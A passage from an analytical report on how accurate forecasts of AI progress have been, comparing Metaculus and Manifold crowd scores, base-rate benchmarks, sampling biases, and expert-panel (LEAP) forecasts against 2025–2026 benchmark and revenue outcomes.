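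The model's score was better further from resolution (0.107) than closer to it (0.128), although the same event should be harder to forecast from further away. The longer-running questions may have been easier for the model, or the difference may be due to chance.

With only 13 questions, luck alone could explain much of the difference between the average Brier scores of 0.254 and 0.207. If a single forecast of 80% turns out wrong instead of right, the average rises by 0.046, which is nearly the whole difference.

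Following the same questions over time avoids the problem of changing samples. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared forecasts made at different times on the same question, and separately compared questions with different horizons. The questions covered all topics and came from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. On both sites, forecasts on a given question became more accurate as its resolution approached. Questions with longer horizons were no harder than others on PredictionBook, while the result on Metaculus was unclear. A commenter objected that the 45,000 Metaculus data points were repeated snapshots of the crowd's forecast on a few hundred questions, so they contained much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

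For AI, the fairest comparison is between the average over a question's whole life and the forecast 10% of the way through it. The April 2023 count gives both for the same 64 questions:

| Community Prediction graded | AI questions | All topics |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole life of the question | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.226 | 0.160 |

This is also the closest available figure to an early spot score. The usual spot time is earlier than the 10% point on any question open for more than a month, so the crowd's spot scores on these questions would probably have been somewhat worse than 0.226. They would not necessarily have been much worse, because a calibrated crowd's expected Brier score is never above 0.25. If the crowd's early forecasts on AI are only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, a few lucky or unlucky outcomes can determine whether its average spot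 score suggests skill.

Another advantage of the 10% point over "six months before resolution" is that anyone who knows when a question is due to close can work it out while the question is open. Nobody can know that an unexpected breakthrough is six months away, so a reader who sees a forecast today can't tell which row of the earlier table applies to it.

### Would a simple base rate have done as well?

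Always forecasting 50% is a weak benchmark, because most events that Metaculus asks about don't happen. A base rate is the share of similar past questions that resolved Yes, so calculating it requires no knowledge of the subject.

The April 2023 count also tested a forecaster who uses only this information. For each question, it took the earlier questions in the same categories and applied Laplace's rule of succession:

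probability = (1 + number that resolved Yes) / (2 + number that resolved).

If 6 of 20 earlier questions had resolved Yes, the forecast would be (6 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 32%. The added 1 and 2 keep the forecast away from 0% and 100% when there are few earlier questions. The rule used only outcomes known when the question opened, so it couldn't benefit from hindsight.

| Forecast | AI questions | All topics |
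|---|---|---|
| Base rate, unchanged throughout | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Base rate, moving steadily to 0% or 100% by the close | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |

The Community Prediction beat both rules, but its lead on AI questions was a third as large as its lead across all topics. The comparison isn't exact, because the test of the rules left out question groups and so covered 56 AI questions, while the Community Prediction covered 64.

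The moving rule was meant to imitate forecasters who become surer as a deadline approaches. It did badly because its forecasts became more certain without using any new information. A forecast that started at 32% and moved steadily to 0% had an average Brier score of 0.03 if the question resolved No, but 0.71 if it resolved Yes. About a third of questions resolved Yes, and the large losses on those outweighed the small gains on the rest.

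In some small categories, even the unchanged base rate beat the crowd. On seven questions about AI milestones, the base rate scored 0.200 and the crowd 0.219 (lower is better). On another series of seven questions, the scores were 0.144 and 0.203. Seven questions are too few to show that base rates work better in either category.

In Dillon's sample, 11 of the 41 events happened. Someone who had forecast 27% for every event would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd's 0.203. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the comparison shows that the crowd gained little from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. It mostly failed to recognize how rarely such events happen within a few months.

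Across questions on all topics, not just AI, Rethink Priorities found that forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook also overestimated the chance of Yes, and that the error seemed to grow with the time left until resolution.

### Which questions get into the sample

Every study here covers only questions that somebody chose to ask and that have since resolved. Metaculus' AI categories include questions about export bans, company strategy, funding and the popularity of research fields, as well as the abilities of AI systems. A good average score across such a mixture may be only weak evidence that a forecast of general AI is accurate. The average also depends on how the questions are written. Adding ten questions about events that almost certainly won't happen will improve the crowd's Brier score without any change in its skill.

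Scoring only the questions that have resolved creates another bias, because a question with a deadline can resolve Yes early but usually can't resolve No until the deadline. Suppose Metaculus opens 100 such questions, each with a four-year deadline and a true 40% chance of Yes, and the Yes outcomes arrive evenly over the four years. The crowd correctly forecasts 40% on each and, for simplicity, never updates.

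| When someone checks | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| After two years | 20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| After four years | 40 | 60 | 0.24 |

After one or two years the crowd looks far too sceptical about progress, but the full set of outcomes shows that its probabilities were right.

The bias is stronger for questions about when something will happen. Dillon found 41 AI questions of this kind, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd's median, and five came before its lower quartile. But by mid-2021, a question about an event that the crowd expected in 2030 could have resolved only if the event came early.

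To reduce this bias, Dillon looked at all 41 date questions, including those still open, and compared how many the crowd had expected to resolve by then with how many did:

| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

For the 11 questions in the bottom three rows, the crowd's probabilities implied at least 5.75 events, and four happened. This suggests the crowd was too optimistic about progress, the opposite of what the resolved questions alone suggested. The evidence is thin, because commenters thought one of the open questions should already have resolved Yes.

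Some questions are missing from the studies because nobody resolved them. In 2021, the writer of many AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Adding 40 questions to a sample of 64 could have changed the results considerably.

The tournament largely avoided early resolution because forecasters predicted a value on a fixed date, and most answers couldn't be known before then. But many of its questions were linked. The 69 resolved questions covered only about 30 different quantities, because Metaculus asked forecasters to predict most of them for two or three dates. For example, three questions on the number of computer-vision papers covered overlapping periods, and all three forecasts were too high.

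Linked questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the scores on any two of Metaculus' 64 binary questions have a correlation of only 0.05, their average is about as uncertain as that of 15 unrelated questions. In the simple model above, this raises the chance that forecasts without any information would match the crowd's score of 0.207 from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Nobody has measured the correlation for these questions, but a common cause such as a sudden advance in language models could easily produce one of that size. Studies that treat the 64 questions as independent therefore understate the uncertainty in their results.

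### Newer and larger samples

The largest recent count of AI questions comes from the play-money market Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis from 2026, covers 4,215 resolved markets tagged "AI", of which 32% resolved Yes. It uses a skill score that compares the Brier score with that of someone who knew this 32% in advance:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b)),

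where b is the share that resolved Yes. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the base rate.

| Price graded | Skill on AI markets | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after opening | 0.165 | 0.181 |
| Halfway to resolution | 0.312 | 0.149 |
| Three days before resolution | 0.637 | 0.079 |

Because all three rows cover the same markets, the improvement isn't due to different questions. The improvement supports what the small Metaculus samples suggested about early spot scores. A few days after opening, forecasts about AI contained some information beyond the base rate, but much less than they did later. Across all topics, markets that lasted about a year had almost no skill three days after opening. Early prices were also about 8 percentage points too high on average, a bias that shrank to about 1 point near resolution.

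These figures are less reliable than their sample size suggests. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and neither fact is known three days after a market opens. When a commenter pointed this out, the writer agreed and planned to withdraw the post for revision. Many of the markets are also linked, and the questions, which Manifold's users write, vary widely in quality. Manifold's Brier score of 0.181 therefore doesn't mean that its traders were better than Metaculus' crowd.

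The closest recent study of Metaculus is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which covers 568 binary questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084, close to its earlier scores at resolution and much better than its scores averaged over time. The questions covered all subjects, and Spiro gives no separate score for AI.

Spiro reports the average error on technology questions, a broader category than AI. The crowd's probabilities averaged 25 percentage points too high on 16 questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, and 8 points too low on eight that resolved afterwards. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for overconfidence about technology, but acknowledges that the change could be noise. If one of the eight later questions had resolved "no" instead of "yes", the average would have shifted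 by 12.5 points, making the crowd's probabilities too high again.

In a survey outside Metaculus about AI progress in 2025, participants' combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

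## Have forecasters expected AI to advance too slowly?

On AI questions that resolved in 2025, open crowds overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. Recruited panels and surveyed researchers have more often underestimated it, and in 2026 nearly all forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

An open crowd, like those on Metaculus and Manifold, consists of whoever chooses to take part. An organisation picks the experts or superforecasters on a panel. Surveys of researchers go to people who have published papers on AI, whether or not they have made forecasts before. Only results from open crowds are direct evidence about a number like the Community Prediction.

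### Two open crowds on the same questions

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast AI progress in 2025. It received usable answers from 421 people, according to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Metaculus ran copies of the questions. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists the Metaculus medians from early 2025, when each question had 7 to 15 forecasters. The other columns below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

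| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting level | Survey median | Metaculus median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
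| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | about $6.4bn | $16bn | $16.3bn | $30.4bn |

Metaculus' crowd overestimated the first three measures and underestimated the other three, though it was nearly right about OSWorld. Its largest error on a benchmark was on FrontierMath, where it expected the best score to rise by 42 percentage points and the score rose by 17.

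Both crowds' revenue forecasts were far too low. Many survey respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7bn, which explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure would still have given $19.2bn. The respondents didn't doubt AI's potential, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

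A Harvard student group answered some of the same questions on Metaculus between 9 and 17 February 2025. Spot scores were based on the group's final forecasts, because the spot time was when the questions closed. The group's median forecast for the best performance on SWE-bench Verified was 94.2%, with an interval from 90.5% to 96.9%. The outcome was 80.9%, far below that interval (Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, 2025). Its median for the best normalized score on RE-Bench was 1.45, and the outcome was 1.13 (Metaculus, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, 2025).

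The group's revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. The outcome was $30.4bn, but Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) gives a median of $18.2bn and an interval from $13.8bn to $26.2bn. In the version open to everyone, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), the median in March 2025 was $17.5bn and the interval ran from $11.1bn to $28.3bn. The outcome was only a little above the upper quartile of this crowd's forecast, so the crowd had put the chance of a figure that high at somewhat less than 25%.

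### Releases, records and policy

Other questions drew larger crowds:

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast (interval) | When it stood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI announce GPT-5? | 1,229 | 14 Aug 2025 (30 Jul to 12 Sep) | At the end | 7 Aug 2025 |
| When will an AI win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics? | 41 | 7 Jan 2026 (17 Mar 2025 to 16 Jun 2027) | December 2024 | 3 Feb 2025 |
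| The same question | 41 | 28 Nov 2025 | At the end | 3 Feb 2025 |
| Best score on MATH by 2025 | 76 | 95% | At the end | 94.8% |
| Best score on the hard part of QuALITY by 2025 | 36 | 80.6 | At the end | 69.7 |
| Will an AI score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026? | 293 | 14% | Autumn 2025 | No |

The crowd's final median for the GPT-5 announcement was only a week late, which makes its forecasts look better than they were over the life of the question. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) lists a time-averaged Baseline score of only 7.0, on a scale that goes up to 183. The question opened in March 2023, and OpenAI made the announcement with about a quarter of the planned forecasting period left. Allowing for that, the crowd's score while the question was open averaged about 9, which means it typically gave the right date only 1.2 times the density that a flat curve would.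 The crowd's Peer score was 59.2, so most participants did worse. The crowd did similarly on Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), with a final median of 12 August and a Baseline score of 11.6.

The crowd clearly expected AI to take longer than it did to win gold at the programming olympiad. In the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), the last median shown was almost ten months after the actual result, and even the start of the interval shown was six weeks after it.

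Forecasts for the two older benchmarks showed no tendency to be too low. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts, and the final median forecast was 11 points too high (elifland, 2022, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*). MATH is a set of competition problems, and the final forecast was almost exact, though forecasters had three years of results by then (Barnett, 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*). The crowd also correctly doubted that an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath in 2025 (Metaculus, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*).

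The crowd's forecast for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, was probably too high. An early median in Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) was 64.6%, with an interval from 50.6% to 75.1%. The best score on the test-makers' own dashboard was 38.3% in early February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). However, Metaculus may have counted scores from other sources.

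Some questions were about OpenAI's decisions. Metaculus' crowd gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk to "medium" or higher, and a 25% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high". The survey's medians were 60% and 30%. OpenAI raised both ratings. Epoch AI found that respondents had doubted that AI could give real help to people without expertise and thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report such a result. The crowd also gave a 52% chance of a higher rating on persuasion, but that question was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

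Forecasts about government policy are harder to use as evidence here. Metaculus' spring 2026 contest for bots included a question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the answer as Yes. A forecaster could have been wrong about that without misjudging the speed of AI.

### Open crowds in 2026

In 2026 an open crowd underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath. In April, traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* put the chance at 35%. By September the best score was 94%, according to Todd.

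Metaculus asked 143 forecasters to predict the highest scores on four AI benchmarks, including Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which contains its hardest problems. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part (*What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*), so any future average for its AI questions will leave that part out.

Open crowds did better on long software tasks. The research group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system completes with a given reliability. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that a system would reach three hours at 80% reliability during the year, and one did so that month.

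### What recruited panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH, QuALITY and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

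The Metaculus crowd's final forecasts were too high for QuALITY and almost exact for MATH. Comparing them with the panel's isn't fair, because the panel forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT, while the crowd could update until the end of 2024.

The institute's current panel is LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At its launch, 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy answered the same questions as superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). About once a month, members forecast things such as benchmark scores, company revenue, hiring and robotics, and explain their reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and about half from their disagreements with one another. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts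 were for far slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with events:

| Measure | Panel's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | On average well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
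| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Mostly about 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath row is the most surprising, because respondents to AI Digest's survey had correctly forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Most LEAP members had at least seven more months of evidence and were forecasting for a date a year later, yet they expected a lower score. Their forecasts varied a lot. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, but even that looks cautious after a score of 53% in 2025. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public have underestimated the pace of progress the most, while AI experts have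 been closer but have still underestimated it.

The revenue comparison adds together figures that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate differently. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic counts the whole price, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. A lead of $10bn over the forecast could partly reflect this difference. Later growth makes the difference matter less, since FutureSearch's *What will Anthropic's total company annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* puts Anthropic alone at about $81bn by the end of October.

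Todd also wrote in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. The misses on benchmarks will stand, because a record score can't fall. But the list may lack forecasts that turn out too high, and Todd's own forecast of $225bn for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 could become one of them.

Not every percentage from LEAP is the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the chance of the scenario, but corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

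### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. All three kinds of forecaster had considered when AI would solve one:

| Who forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open crowd: 14 people on Metaculus | January 2025 | Median of December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030 |
| Panel: LEAP's experts | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 |
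| Survey: over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Metaculus' small crowd had the earliest date despite having the strictest conditions. The Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI working on its own and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, whereas LEAP also counted AI that substantially helped people to find a solution. The question's range of dates starts in 2030, so whoever wrote it seems to have thought an earlier date unlikely, yet the crowd put 39% of its probability on dates before 2030. If a journal publishes a qualifying proof before then, the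 crowd's median will have been years late, but its score will be quite good.

Forecasts made shortly before the event were hardly better. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would do so by December 2027, and explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

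### Did forecasters misread the trend?

One of Todd's explanations is that people read steady growth on the wrong scale. If a benchmark score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the small rise and expects another small one.

FrontierMath allows a rough test. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so log-odds are a better scale for the whole range. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 knew that the score was 40.7% and extended the past year's trend by nine months, to September 2026:

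| Starting point for the trend | Extended in percentage points | Extended in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, at the start of December 2024 | 67% | 89% |
| 24%, after OpenAI announced its o3 model later that month | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Using the right scale would have made forecasts much more accurate for people who treated o3's jump as part of the trend (first row). It would hardly have helped people who treated the jump as a single leap (second row), because their forecasts would have been far too low on either scale.

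The explanation also fits open crowds poorly. Some survey respondents forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores reasoned that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. This is the kind of reasoning Todd recommends, but their forecasts were too high.

Todd's other explanation is that forecasters expected progress to return to its earlier, slower pace. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The top score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. Todd often forecast a pace about halfway between these two trends. A forecast of 10 points a year falls behind the newer trend by about three and a half months for every year ahead.

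There was some reason to expect a slowdown at the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, but suggested that the data could also reflect a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to nearly the old rate.

A forecast made in August 2025 of the time horizon at the end of 2026, using the old 210-day trend, would have come true about six months early if the 135-day trend had continued. The LEAP panel's forecast of three hours came true about eight months early, so expecting a return to the old trend could explain most of that error. It can't explain the error on LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed the panel's typical forecast for the end of 2026 at least a year early.

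Revenue forecasters may also have assumed that growth would slow, as it usually does when companies get larger. But OpenAI and Anthropic continued to more than double their revenue each year even after it reached billions of dollars.

### Or were they unlucky?

Alexander reports that some experts see no problem to explain. Even good forecasters will sometimes miss several times in the same direction, especially if one event affects many questions. For example, a new way of training models to reason could increase revenue and raise scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks at the same time.

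All five outcomes in the LEAP table were above the forecast. If each outcome was equally likely to fall above or below its forecast and the questions were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The chance would rise to 1 in 6 if the forecast errors were normally distributed and partly due to a common cause, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two.

With that correlation, each error behaves like its own random draw minus one draw shared by all five. All five errors are positive only if the shared draw is the lowest of the six, which happens one time in six, so a run of five misses in the same direction is unremarkable.

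This defence works for one batch of forecasts, but it is weaker when the same thing happens to forecasts from 2022, 2025 and the summer of 2026, as it did for the institute's panels and the forecasters Alexander describes. Three batches is still a small sample, and people remember surprising successes better than milestones that were not reached.

Older evidence also doesn't show that forecasters consistently err in one direction. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. In Metaculus' AI tournament, forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on most other things.

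### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much public opinion would change. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

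A habit of forecasting something close to the present could explain both these successes and the failures on benchmarks. Such forecasts are right about employment as long as little changes, and wrong about test scores when they jump. Being right about the economy so far is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would notice when it was about to change.

Some economic questions are still open. In June 2026, 11 people on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that US employment in finance, insurance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. The median LEAP expert expects the largest technology companies to keep hiring few people with a year or less of experience, and some members cite AI as a cause.

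### AI forecasters and a simple correction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander says that the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, just as people have. Both human and AI forecasters rely heavily on past rates of change, which are a poor guide when the rate changes.

That reliance isn't always a mistake. The AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch predicts that Anthropic's growth will slow, and there is some evidence for this. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. The forecast is for May 2027, so nobody can score it yet.

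If the crowd had expected gains a quarter larger, its medians would have been less accurate on four of Metaculus' six numeric questions from early 2025 (FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld) and more accurate on two (Cybench and revenue). The FrontierMath median, already 25 points too high, would have risen by another 10. The same change would have made the survey's medians more accurate on three questions and less accurate on three. It should have improved most of the forecasts if forecasts of AI were usually too slow.

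The correction would have improved LEAP's forecasts, but nobody could have learned that from the open crowds' results in 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She made new forecasts in January 2026, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those on software engineering already felt much too conservative. Lowering benchmark forecasts to correct for 2025 would have been the wrong change for 2026.

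Widening the intervals would have improved these forecasts more than shifting them all towards faster or slower progress. Four of the Metaculus questions, on SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, revenue and the programming olympiad, have a settled result and an interval recorded at least six weeks before the outcome. (The FrontierMath interval, from 52% to 78.5%, is in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).) All four outcomes fell outside their intervals. Two showed less progress than forecast and two showed more, so no shift in one direction could have corrected them all. Doubling the distance from the median to each quartile would have brought three of the four outcomes inside.
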